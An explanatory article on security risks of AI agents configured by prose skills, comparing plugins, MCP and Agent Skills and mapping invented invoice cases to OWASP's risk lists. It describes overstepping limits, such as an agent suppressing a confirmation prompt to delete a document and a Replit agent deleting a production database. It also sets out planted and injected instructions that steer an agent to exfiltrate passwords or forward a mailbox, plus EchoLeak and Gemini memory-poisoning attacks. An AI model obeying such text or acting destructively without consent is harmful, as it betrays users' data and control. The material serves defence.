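# Security threat classification for AI agents configured in natural language

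## What happens when an agent's configuration is written in prose?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or send messages. People extend agents with skills, plugins, tool descriptions and project rule files, much of which is ordinary prose. The model receives a sentence such as "ask the user before entering large amounts" and acts on it. Such prose configuration does a job that settings files and program code do in conventional software, and it can do the same damage, from leaked passwords to deleted records.

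Security threat classification sorts such dangers into named categories. Programmers have long had categories for flaws in code, but the work on prose configuration is recent and unfinished. Much of it comes from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks), MITRE (a US non-profit that catalogues software flaws and attack methods) and NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). Some of the categories now applied to prose are new, and others were originally made for code.

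### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. OpenAI, in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), explained that this text can contain useful instructions but that another process has to carry them out. That other process is a program, usually known as the runtime or harness, and it works in a loop:

1. The runtime puts together a text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools, and the user's request. This text goes into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once.
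2. The model continues the text. The continuation may be an answer to the user, or it may be a request for a tool, such as "read this file", in a format that the runtime recognises.
3. The runtime runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
4. The model continues the longer text, and so on until it stops asking for tools.

An ordinary program keeps its settings in fields with fixed meanings, and a nonsensical value usually produces an error. A sentence in an agent's context window has no such fields, and rewriting it can change the agent's behaviour without any change to the code.

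### How a skill loads

A skill is a folder that extends an agent, built around an instruction file named SKILL.md. Here is an invented and harmless one, for an agent that files invoices arriving by email:

```
---
name: file-invoices
description: Files invoices that arrive by email and enters them in the
  ledger. Use when the user asks to file, sort or record invoices.
allowed-tools: Read Write Bash(python:*)
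---

# Filing invoices

1. Find unread emails that have an invoice attached.
2. Read the supplier, the date and the amount from each invoice.
3. Save the invoice in the folder invoices/, under the supplier's name.
4. If the amount is above 5,000 euros, ask the user before going on.
5. Run scripts/add_to_ledger.py to enter the amount in the ledger.
```

The lines between the dashes are the frontmatter, written in YAML, a simple notation for labelled fields. Everything below is the body. The agent reads the folder piece by piece, a design its makers named progressive disclosure.

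At start-up the runtime searches certain directories for skills and shows the model only the name and description of each, leaving the numbered steps on the disk. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, the name and description take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word).

Then the user writes "please file this week's invoices". According to Agent Skills' guide for agent developers on adding skills support, most runtimes let the model choose the skill instead of matching keywords. The model compares the request with the descriptions and opens the SKILL.md that seems to fit, often with the tool it uses to read any other file. This brings the whole body into the context. Users can also call a skill by name, in which case the runtime inserts the text itself.

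*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents the choice of whether to load a skill as a function r(q, m), which equals 1 if a skill with name and description m is relevant to the request q, and 0 otherwise. The model computes r by reading q and m. The skill's author writes m, so they can word the description so that the skill loads more often.

The model uses scripts and reference files last, and only if the task needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the launch post for the format, gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. The model reads the skill's SKILL.md, then a second file about filling in forms, and then does the user's task. A bundled Python script can extract the form fields without loading the script or the PDF into the context. This saves tokens, but Li and colleagues point out a drawback, which is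 that the model gets the script's output but not its code. In the invoice skill, add_to_ledger.py could do far more than its name suggests, and the model would receive only what the script printed.

Instructions also tend to stay in the agent's context once loaded. Runtimes shorten or drop older messages when a conversation grows too long, but the Agent Skills guide advises runtime builders to exempt skill text, because losing it would silently make the agent worse. So a sentence that loaded with the first invoice may still affect what the agent does hours later.

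Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap": the user approves the actions a skill declares at installation, but the skill gets access to every action open to the agent. The invoice skill declares that it reads mail, saves files and runs one script, while the agent may also be able to send mail, delete folders and open network connections. According to Li and colleagues, the approval then holds for every later session and carries over to edited versions of the skill, because it attaches to the skill's identity and not to a fixed version of the text. The range of actions open to the agent depends on the runtime. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's API, but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unless the user turns on the isolation modes that Claude Code now has.

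### What a parser checks

A parser is a program that splits a file into parts by fixed rules. For the invoice skill, the division of labour between parser and model looks like this:

| Part of the skill | What a program can check | What only the model interprets |
|---|---|---|
| name | At most 64 characters; lowercase letters, digits and hyphens; same as the folder's name | Little |
| description | Present; at most 1,024 characters | Whether the skill fits the user's request |
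| allowed-tools | Whether a tool is on the list, if the runtime reads the field at all | Little |
| The numbered steps | Nothing | Everything |
| scripts/add_to_ledger.py | Syntax, and whatever ordinary code scanners look for | When to run it, and on what input |

The Agent Skills specification places "no format restrictions" on a skill's body, and the validator that comes with it checks only the frontmatter. Runtimes may be even less strict. The Agent Skills guide recommends that they warn when a name is too long or differs from the folder's name but load the skill anyway, and that they skip a skill only if its description is missing or its YAML is unreadable. These checks are meant to ensure compatibility, so a malicious skill can pass all of them.

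Step 4 of the invoice skill, for example, is a spending limit written as an instruction to the model. The model will probably follow it, but may misread an amount or treat the user as having already agreed. Accounting software would enforce the same limit with a comparison in the code, and an amount of 5,001 euros would stop the program every time.

The allowed-tools field comes closest to a real restriction, but it is unreliable. The specification marks it as experimental and describes it as a list of "pre-approved" tools, which could mean that the agent may use no others or only that it need not ask before using these. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tools, whereas Anthropic's kit for building agents does not read it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, liked how small the specification was when it came out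 but called it "quite heavily under-specified" (Willison, 2025).

*From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to extract the missing structure from prose automatically. The paper starts from the trade-off that natural language is easy for people to write but hard for machines to check. A skill file also mixes together when to use the skill, what steps to take and what those steps touch. The researchers used a language model to convert skills into a typed graph of phases and actions. People audited 100 of the conversions and judged 83% to be supported by the original text. This is useful for search and review, but it falls well short of what a parser does for code, and the extraction still depends on a language model's interpretation.

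### From plugins to skills

Earlier ways of extending a model left less to interpretation. For ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, developers supplied a manifest (a short file of labelled fields) and an OpenAPI specification (a machine-readable list of the requests a web service accepts and the type of each value). The model could only fill in requests from that list, and the developer's server carried them out, so no plugin code ran on the user's machine. Li and colleagues add that every plugin went through a mandatory review, partly automated and partly human, before it appeared in the store.

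This design also used prose. The manifest had a field named "description_for_model", and OpenAI put the documentation of each enabled plugin into the model's context. A developer quoting OpenAI's documentation in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* noted that users could not see this text, and that plugins had to ask for confirmation before POST requests, the type of web request that submits data. Before the launch, OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection. So plugins and skills differ only in degree. A plugin's prose could mislead the model, but a reviewer could go through a list of the actions available to the plugin.

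Li and colleagues say plugin adoption was low because writing an OpenAPI specification takes programming skill and because typed requests to a remote server are a poor way to describe a procedure with many steps. According to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could no longer start conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024 or continue existing ones from 9 April.

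The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard through which agents find and call external tools. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 applications to 50 tools could take up to 500 separate integrations. With one, each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once. MCP has typed parameters, as plugins did, but lacks the other protections plugins had. A server may run on the user's own machine with the user's access, and people usually install servers straight from code repositories, with no required review. In December 2025 the protocol moved to a new body under the Linux Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

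Anthropic followed with Agent Skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Agent Skills also dropped the typed interface, which lets the person who knows the work write the instructions. In *Agent Skills*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, Jones describes how employees in all kinds of jobs at the marketing company Brainlabs submit skills through a shared workspace, and colleagues review them before they reach anyone's agent. By contrast, Li and colleagues found no mandatory security review at any of the major public marketplaces.

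They also rated the three mechanisms on four properties defined in the specifications: the format of the instructions, the separation of instructions from data, the declaration of capabilities, and the scope of the trust a user grants. They rated plugins as protected and skills as exposed on all four. The ratings are the authors' judgement, but the facts behind them are easy to check. Properties that depend on the runtime, such as sandboxing, vary too much to give skills a single rating.

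Use of the format has still grown quickly. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports more than 70 agent platforms that support it, a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones specifies that the million skills are listings on one popular registry, skills.sh. When the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced the transfer on 22 October, versioned releases of the standard, and security guidance for people who write and install skills, were still items on a proposed roadmap.

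The word "plugin" is in use again with a different meaning. *Submit plugins*, OpenAI's current instructions for developers, describes a plugin as a package that can hold skills, an MCP server or both. Developers again submit plugins for review before publication, but reviewers may now have to judge mostly prose.

### What a security classification is for

A classification gives the same problem the same name wherever it occurs. Without shared names, nobody can count how often a problem occurs, compare the findings of two scanners, or tell whether a set of safeguards leaves a gap. Two people who look at the same case should put it in the same category, and the category should help them choose a remedy.

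Security people classify several different things, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. SQL injection, a well-known problem in conventional software, shows the differences. Programs use SQL, a language, to send commands to databases. Suppose an online shop's search box builds its database command by pasting in whatever the customer typed. A customer who types pieces of SQL can then change the command and perhaps read other customers' records.

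| Term | Meaning | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A type of flaw in design, code or configuration that can lead to a vulnerability | Building database commands by pasting in outside text |
| Vulnerability | A particular exploitable flaw in a particular product | The search page of version 4.1 of this shop program |
| Attack technique | A method that an attacker uses | Typing SQL into an input field so that the database runs it |
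| Threat | Someone or something that could cause harm | A gang that sells customer data and can reach the search page |
| Risk | How likely the harm is, and how bad, for a particular owner | High for a shop with 200,000 customers; close to nil for a test copy with made-up data |
| Missing control | A safeguard that ought to be there and is not | No parameterised queries |

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types, lists this weakness as CWE-89. A vulnerability in a particular product usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register of known flaws. The missing control here is a parameterised query. Li and colleagues explain that such a query sends the command and the customer's text to the database through separate channels, so the text can never become part of the command. They argue that skills have no equivalent of those channels, which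 is important in deciding whether a harmful instruction is an old kind of flaw or a new one.

People need different information about a security threat depending on their job. A programmer needs to know the weakness to avoid repeating it. Whoever runs the software needs the CVE number to check for an update, while the network monitoring team looks for signs of the attack technique. Managers mostly ask about risk, and auditors about controls. Published classifications differ in the same way. OWASP's lists rank risks, CWE sorts weaknesses, and other catalogues sort attack techniques, so one incident can correctly carry three different labels.

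### Three things that can go wrong with the invoices

The invoice skill can cause harm in at least three ways, which differ in who wrote the harmful words and where they are.

In **case A, the planted instruction**, the skill's author has added a sentence to the body instructing the agent to send the user's passwords and access keys to an outside address after filing the invoices. The frontmatter is valid, and the description is accurate but incomplete. When the user asks for the week's invoices, the agent files them properly and then sends the passwords and keys, using the user's own permissions. Criminals have already spread malicious skills through public marketplaces. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and reading all the bundled files of any other skill first. This is sound advice against case A because a reader can find the added sentence, but it helps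 less if the author adds the sentence in a later update.

**Case B, the injected instruction.** The skill is the harmless one printed above. An outsider sends an invoice containing an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to another address. Step 2 of the skill has the agent read the invoice, so the instruction enters the agent's context, and the agent may carry it out.

This is prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its developer or user. It is possible because the model receives instructions and the material it works on in the same form. Where the model opens skills with its ordinary file-reading tool, even SKILL.md arrives as a file-reading result, just like the invoice. The Agent Skills guide suggests that runtimes wrap skill text in identifying tags to help the model tell it apart from the rest. That may well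 help, but the model still has to interpret the tags, and no program stops it from obeying text outside them. Some models resist injection far better than others.

Definitions of prompt injection vary. Li and colleagues divide it into a "direct" form, which originates when somebody writes the skill, and an "indirect" form, which originates when the agent runs it, so the planted sentence in case A would also count. Case A fits the narrower definition badly because the user installed the skill and meant the agent to follow it.

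**Case C, the ambiguous instruction.** There is no attacker in this case. The author adds a sixth step, "Tidy up old files when done," meaning temporary downloads. The agent finds four-year-old invoices in the folder, treats them as old files and deletes them, but the user needed them for a tax inspection.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *No Attack Required* that non-malicious skills go wrong in ordinary use. They searched 402 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime, for cases where a harmless request would make an agent break a safety rule in the skill's own text. Their program generated requests, ran each one several times in a sandbox, recorded every tool call, and checked the record for forbidden sequences, such as a deletion with no confirmation before it. It found violations in 120 of the skills. One skill, for the document service Coda,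 required explicit confirmation for deletions "in interactive mode". When asked to delete a document, the agent judged that it was not in interactive mode, added the option that suppresses the confirmation prompt, and deleted the document. A language model had rated the skill's rules as clear and well written.

Case C is harder to catch than this. The Coda skill contained a rule, however vague, to check the agent's behaviour against, but the invoice skill has no rule about old records. The agent followed the line it was given, and the deletion is wrong only because it conflicts with the user's purpose, which the file doesn't state. A search for broken rules would miss it.

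The terms used for the online shop fit some of the three cases better than others. Case A clearly has a threat and an attack technique, but "vulnerability" is an odd word for a skill that works just as its author intended. Case B has a technique with an established name, but it is hard to say whether the flawed product is the skill, the runtime or the model. Case C has no attack technique, but it still carries a risk. Requiring the user to confirm before the runtime deletes anything is an obvious control that would have prevented the loss.

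## Where do OWASP's lists for AI applications put prompts, plugins and tools?

OWASP published its first Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2023, five months after ChatGPT Plugins came out, and included a separate entry for plugins. The next edition dropped that entry and added one about prompts. In December 2025 OWASP published a second list, for agents. Both lists rank risks, so they are mainly useful for deciding what to work on first. People also use the entry numbers to label particular incidents and flaws, but the lists work less well for that.

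### What happened to the plugin entry

In the first edition, OWASP's *LLM07* entry, Insecure Plugin Design, describes plugins that accept free text from the model "with no validation or type checking", so an attacker who can influence the model can pass a harmful request to the plugin. One example is a plugin that accepts raw SQL instead of separate parameters. Another treats everything the model sends as if the user had written it, and acts on it without a further permission check. OWASP mainly recommended strict, typed input with range checks, plus manual confirmation for sensitive plugins.

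For the invoice skill, this advice means that the script add_to_ledger.py should take the supplier, the date and the amount as separate values and reject an amount that isn't a number. That is sensible, but it deals with text going from the model into the plugin. Text also reaches the model through the plugin's description and results, and the entry has very little on that. The closest example is a weather plugin that a malicious user can point at their own web address, whose contents then reach the model.

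LLM07, Insecure Plugin Design, was for people who write plugins. LLM05, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covered installing somebody else's plugin. In one LLM05 scenario, an attacker offers a flight-search plugin that generates fake links to scam sites, which is close to case A, the planted instruction. OWASP advised developers to use only reputable plugins, test them, and keep an inventory of all components. LLM05 referred readers to LLM07 for how to evaluate a third-party plugin, but LLM07 referred them back to LLM05.

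The 2025 edition has no plugin entry. According to Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security*, a vendor's commentary, parts of it moved to Excessive Agency, which had been on the list from the start. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* speaks of "extensions", which different vendors call tools, skills or plugins. It defines the risk as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP gives three root causes:

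- Excessive functionality: a tool chosen for reading documents can also change and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also write to it.
- Excessive autonomy: a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

The word "skills" in that entry is older than the Agent Skills format and refers to functions that a model can call. A model reads and follows the body of a SKILL.md file rather than calling it. So OWASP's advice to cut unneeded functions applies well to the tools a skill uses but is hard to apply to the skill's sentences.

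The 2025 edition dropped the malicious plugin from its supply chain entry. The thirteen scenarios in OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* involve models, datasets, adapters (add-on files that modify a model), conventional software and hardware, but no plugins. OWASP still told readers to vet their suppliers. In the Excessive Agency entry, a malicious extension appears only as one possible source of prompt injection. For case A, the 2025 edition therefore offered plenty of advice on limiting the damage but little on checking a skill before installing it.

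### Prompts as something that can leak

OWASP's new entry about prompts was *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. Despite its name, the entry mostly argues against the idea that the danger lies in outsiders reading the prompt. It advises developers to assume that the prompt is not secret, to keep passwords out of it, and not to use it "as a security control".

One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. Step 4 of the invoice skill similarly requires the agent to ask the user before entering anything above 5,000 euros. A dishonest supplier who found out about the rule could bill 4,999 euros, or split one large bill into two. OWASP considers it a mistake to leave such checks to the model at all, so hiding the rule better would be a poor fix. It wants developers to enforce the checks in a separate system, which for the invoices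 would be the accounting software.

In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang, a former contributor to the list, called this "a decent discussion under confusing name". He thinks the risk is that developers believe the prompt won't leak. He would also have moved the advice to keep all security controls outside the model from fourth to first in OWASP's list of mitigations.

In 2026 OWASP renamed the entry to Hidden Context Exposure and widened it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, it now covers everything in the context window that the end user doesn't see, including tool descriptions, developer instructions and policy text that the application retrieves. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide, gives the example of an attacker who extracts a model's tool descriptions. No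 password leaks, but the attacker learns the tools' names and parameters and can aim later injections at them. SecureFlag rates the severity from informational, if the hidden text contains nothing sensitive, up to critical, if it contains passwords or if the application relies on its secrecy to enforce permissions.

The wider entry covers most prose configuration, at least where the user can't see it, but it is still about confidentiality. The planted sentence in case A causes harm when the model follows it, and would do so even if everyone could read it.

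### The 2026 ranking

OWASP (2026) published the third edition in August. The table shows where each entry stood before.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 3, as Training Data Poisoning |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 4, as Model Denial of Service |
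| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9, as Overreliance |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | none |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | none |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | 2, as Insecure Output Handling |

The current list no longer includes Insecure Plugin Design or Model Theft, which was tenth on the 2023 list. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers the databases from which an application fetches documents for the model. Improper Output Handling covers programs that use a model's output without checking it.

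Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. Invicti explains that for this edition OWASP also collected 7,714 reported incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the final score and the incidents one-quarter.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the vote, but on the incident data alone it would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may well be true, but a low count can't establish it, because the incidents came largely from vulnerability databases and an injection, as in case B, is often hard to attribute to one product.

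Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom among practitioners and near the top in the incidents. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's commentary, concludes that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker. OWASP's own finding, as Invicti quotes it, covers how often such failures happen, not what they cost. The finding is still a reason to take case C, the ambiguous instruction, as seriously as the two attacks.

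The two sources agreed on Excessive Agency. It rose further than any other entry except Unbounded Consumption, which climbed four places. In OWASP's announcement of the new edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advises developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do (OWASP, 2026).

### A separate list for agents

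The 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 also defines its scope as models that work as components inside an application. Once a model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger events elsewhere, OWASP refers readers to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications as well. That list is known as the ASI Top 10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The invoice agent reads mail, writes files and runs a script, so both lists apply to it.

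The initiative published the ASI Top 10 in December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of both the initiative and the list, lists a core team of nine people. A review board of eleven included staff from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and hundreds of other people contributed. The team also consulted banks, companies and government bodies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

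The same initiative had earlier produced *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a numbered catalogue of threats to agents. OWASP describes it as a reference based on threat modelling, which means systematically working out what could go wrong in a system. The Top 10 builds on this catalogue, and according to Sotiropoulos, the aim was to focus attention on ten risks, add real incidents and practical remedies, and map each risk to the catalogue and to other standards.

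The list also introduced a principle called "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The name echoes least privilege, the long-standing rule that a program should have no more access than its job requires. An invoice agent, for example, may need permission to move and replace files in the invoice folder, so least privilege allows it that access. Least agency also concerns whether the agent should decide by itself which files to remove, or propose a list and wait for approval.

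The ten entries are:

| Entry | What happens |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker uses natural-language input to change what the agent is trying to achieve |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent acts with access it should not have, for example through another agent's leaked credentials |
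| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tools, prompts, models or agents from outside bring in harmful behaviour |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or harmful content in the agent's memory or context steers what it does later |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
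| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through a chain of connected agents |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent too much |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and becomes a threat from inside |

Four of these bear directly on prose configuration.

ASI01, goal hijack, mainly covers prompt injection and its effect on an agent's plan. In Sotiropoulos's example, a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. The user doesn't have to click on anything, and Copilot acts with the user's own permissions.

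Tool misuse (ASI02) can consist entirely of steps the agent is allowed to take. In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool accepts commands in ordinary language, such as a request to clean out old items and provide a summary. An attacker supplies input that makes the agent treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then sends the summary and the affected data through its usual email tool. Case C is nearly the same, except that it has no attacker.

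The supply chain entry, ASI04, restores what the LLM list lost in 2025. It covers third-party tools, extensions, MCP servers and "prompt packs" that an agent loads at runtime and trusts without much checking. A skill from a marketplace fits easily. The example in the slides fits less well. In it, an attacker manipulates the metadata or parameters of a GitHub tool, the tool's output then suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out. This example would fit equally well under goal hijack.

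The final name of ASI06 is "Memory & Context Poisoning", according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a financial industry group's index of the list. The release candidate called it "Memory & Context Injection". The slides describe an attack on Google's Gemini in which an attacker gets text into the model's long-term memory, and the model still follows it weeks later. For invoices, the equivalent would be a supplier's document that makes the agent save a false rule about which payments need approval. The definition also includes the context window, which every injected instruction enters, so read literally, the entry would cover all of case B. It is more useful as a label for instructions that last beyond the task in which they arrived, because these remain in memory after the conversation is closed and need to be cleaned up.

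OWASP also has a Top 10 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a vendor's guide, recommends the MCP list for tool connections and the ASI list for autonomous actions, delegated identities and memory. Akto acknowledges that the lists overlap, and a tool description that misleads the model could fall under any of them. OWASP's *Resources Library* offers a crosswalk that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to outside frameworks. OWASP has since given skills their own list, the AST10.

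### Attacks, conditions and consequences on one list

The entries name different kinds of things. Prompt Injection and Agent Goal Hijack are attacks. Excessive Agency is a condition, since a system can have too many permissions for years without causing harm. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Cascading Failures are consequences, and Supply Chain is a route by which threats enter a system. One event can therefore correctly fall under several entries. TechRepublic describes a chain that covers four of the ten entries, running from goal hijack to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and ending with people trusting the result too much.

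Overlap between entries does little harm in a list of priorities, since a manager can worry about an attack and its consequence at the same time, but it causes more trouble when people count incidents. Suppose an injected email leads to a leak of customer data. One analyst could reasonably file the incident under Prompt Injection and another under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Without a rule for choosing between them, the totals partly reflect the analysts' habits. This may have affected the incident data behind the 2026 ranking, where prompt injection came out so low and disclosure high.

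Some of the overlap is unrelated to cause and effect. The critic rharang found that the 2025 edition did not adequately distinguish Data and Model Poisoning from Supply Chain. He thought OWASP could divide Vector and Embedding Weaknesses among Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. He also wanted to rename Excessive Agency "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", which would name the missing control instead of the condition and so make the remedy clear. He still considered the list a net good.

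### Where the three invoice cases go

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition defines prompt injection as input from an attacker or a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Read literally, this could include even case C, where the line about tidying up had an effect its author never wanted. A label that broad doesn't help in choosing a remedy, so the table uses the entries that fit each case more closely.

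| Case | LLM Top 10, 2026 | ASI Top 10 | Advice that goes with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted instruction | LLM04 Supply Chain | ASI04 | Vet the supplier, check signatures, fix the version, use a sandbox |
| B: injected instruction | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI01; ASI02 | Filter input, remove unneeded tools, have the user approve outgoing mail |
| C: ambiguous instruction | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02, loosely | Restrict deletion, ask the user first |

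**Case A** is the easiest to place. Invicti reports that the 2026 supply chain entry includes "artifact-trust failure", which presumably means misplaced trust in a file from outside, and ASI04 covers prompts that an agent loads from third parties. Sotiropoulos recommends signed manifests and pinned versions, but these would not reliably stop this attack. A signature proves who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but the invoice skill's author could sign the sentence about passwords along with everything else. Pinning keeps the user on a fixed version until someone has checked the next, which helps if the author adds the sentence in an update but not if it was there on the first day. A sandbox that blocks unknown outside addresses would stop the theft in both situations.

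Case B needs two labels from each list, one for the attack and one for what made it harmful, and the two lead to different fixes. Under ASI01, Sotiropoulos recommends cleaning and filtering the input, which may or may not catch the instruction in the invoice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, for prompt injection in general, OWASP now advises developers to assume an attack will eventually get through and to limit what the model can do afterwards. The Excessive Agency entry gives specific ways to do this. In its main scenario, an assistant summarises a user's email, and a malicious message tricks it into forwarding sensitive information. OWASP offers three remedies: a mail tool that can only read messages, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user presses "send" on every message.

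All three measures would work for the invoices, and the first two wouldn't remove anything the task needs, because filing invoices doesn't require sending mail. But the skill's author can't put any of them in place by editing SKILL.md, because whoever runs the agent chooses the tools and logins. OWASP's lists are written for developers of whole applications, and with skills, the author, the maker of the runtime and the user divide that role among them.

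In case C, Excessive Agency fits best, because OWASP's definition doesn't depend on an attacker and the 2025 text mentions "poorly-engineered benign prompts" as a possible trigger. The fit is slightly imperfect, since OWASP writes of ambiguous *outputs* from the model, whereas here the instruction was ambiguous and the resulting command to delete the files was clear. On the ASI list the nearest entry is tool misuse, although OWASP assumes there that someone is manipulating the agent. Rogue Agents is a possible alternative, because Sotiropoulos illustrates it with an accident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. The invoice agent, however, was carrying out a line in its instructions.

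OWASP's remedies for Excessive Agency include a confirmation step, which would have saved the invoices. A tool that could not delete files would also have saved them. The entry lists a badly written prompt among the triggers, but none of its preventive measures is to write the instruction more clearly. This follows from OWASP's general view that nobody should rely on a prompt for safety. Still, replacing "old files" with "the temporary files you downloaded for this task" would take the skill's author a minute, and it is the only fix the author can make alone.

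## How does OWASP's list for agent skills divide the risks?

The LLM and ASI lists treat a skill as one outside component among many. OWASP also has a list for skills alone, the Agentic Skills Top 10 (AST10), which is an early-stage or "incubator" project led by the AI security researcher Ken Huang. The fullest text is OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), version 0.5, which came out in June. The project's overview page from March already carries a "1.0" badge, but its timeline plans version 1.0 for the last quarter of 2026. Some of the project is still only planned, including a data service whose address OWASP's *API Documentation* already gives.

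On the overview page, OWASP assigns each of its lists to a layer. The LLM and ASI lists cover the model and its reasoning, the MCP list covers the protocol, and the AST10 covers the content of skills. The AST10 explicitly excludes risks of the model itself. In case B, the injected instruction, the attack is therefore on one list and the skill it passes through is on another.

### The ten entries

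For each entry, OWASP gives a reason why the risk is "unique to skills". The last column of the table condenses these reasons.

| Entry | Severity | What goes wrong | Why OWASP considers it special to skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST01 Malicious Skills | Critical | Attackers publish skills with hidden harmful code or instructions | The attack can use prose as well as code |
| AST02 Supply Chain Compromise | Critical | Attackers abuse registries, accounts or dependencies to spread harmful skills | Publishing took only a SKILL.md and a week-old GitHub account; a skill gets all the agent's credentials |
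| AST03 Over-Privileged Skills | High | A skill has more access than its job needs | Permission checks look at the tool call, not the intent behind it |
| AST04 Insecure Metadata | High | A skill's name, description or declared permissions mislead | People, and increasingly agents, decide what to install from the metadata |
| AST05 Unsafe Deserialization | High | Reading a skill's files makes the runtime execute hidden code | Loading is automatic, often silent, and has the agent's full permissions |
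| AST06 Weak Isolation | High | Skills run with the same access as the agent | Agents have broad permissions by design, and sandboxing was an afterthought |
| AST07 Update Drift | Medium | Installed skills miss fixes or take in harmful updates | Individuals install skills without any patch management, and a fake fix looks like a real one |
| AST08 Poor Scanning | Medium | Scanners made for code miss harmful skills | Prose can express the same harmful act in endless ways |
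| AST09 No Governance | Medium | Organisations don't know which skills they have, and nobody approves them | Software inventory tools have no concept of a skill |
| AST10 Cross-Platform Reuse | Medium | Security settings get lost when a skill moves to another platform | There is no universal skill format |

Deserialization means turning the text of a file back into data a program can use. Some YAML readers will run code specified in the file, which is the flaw behind AST05. The publishing rule under AST02 comes from ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills.

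Most of the risks on the list are not unique to skills. *Skills registry threat models* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares skill marketplaces with package managers, the programs that download and install code libraries. A skill can declare dependencies from several package managers at once, so all the threats known from packages apply to skills too. Nesbitt points out that, unlike a package, a skill adds its text to the agent's prompt, so it can carry prompt injections as well as malicious code.

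By that test, only the reasons under AST01, AST03 and AST08 depend on prose. AST05 is the same parser flaw that occurs in any program that loads YAML carelessly. Most of the other reasons reflect a young ecosystem with few safeguards, and they would matter less if registries and runtimes matured. Categories made for conventional code should therefore apply to more than half of the AST10 with little change.

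AST04 lies in between, because a skill's description is prose that also affects which skill the model chooses. OWASP's scenarios are mostly about installation, such as registering a company's name before the company does, and don't cover this effect on the model's choice.

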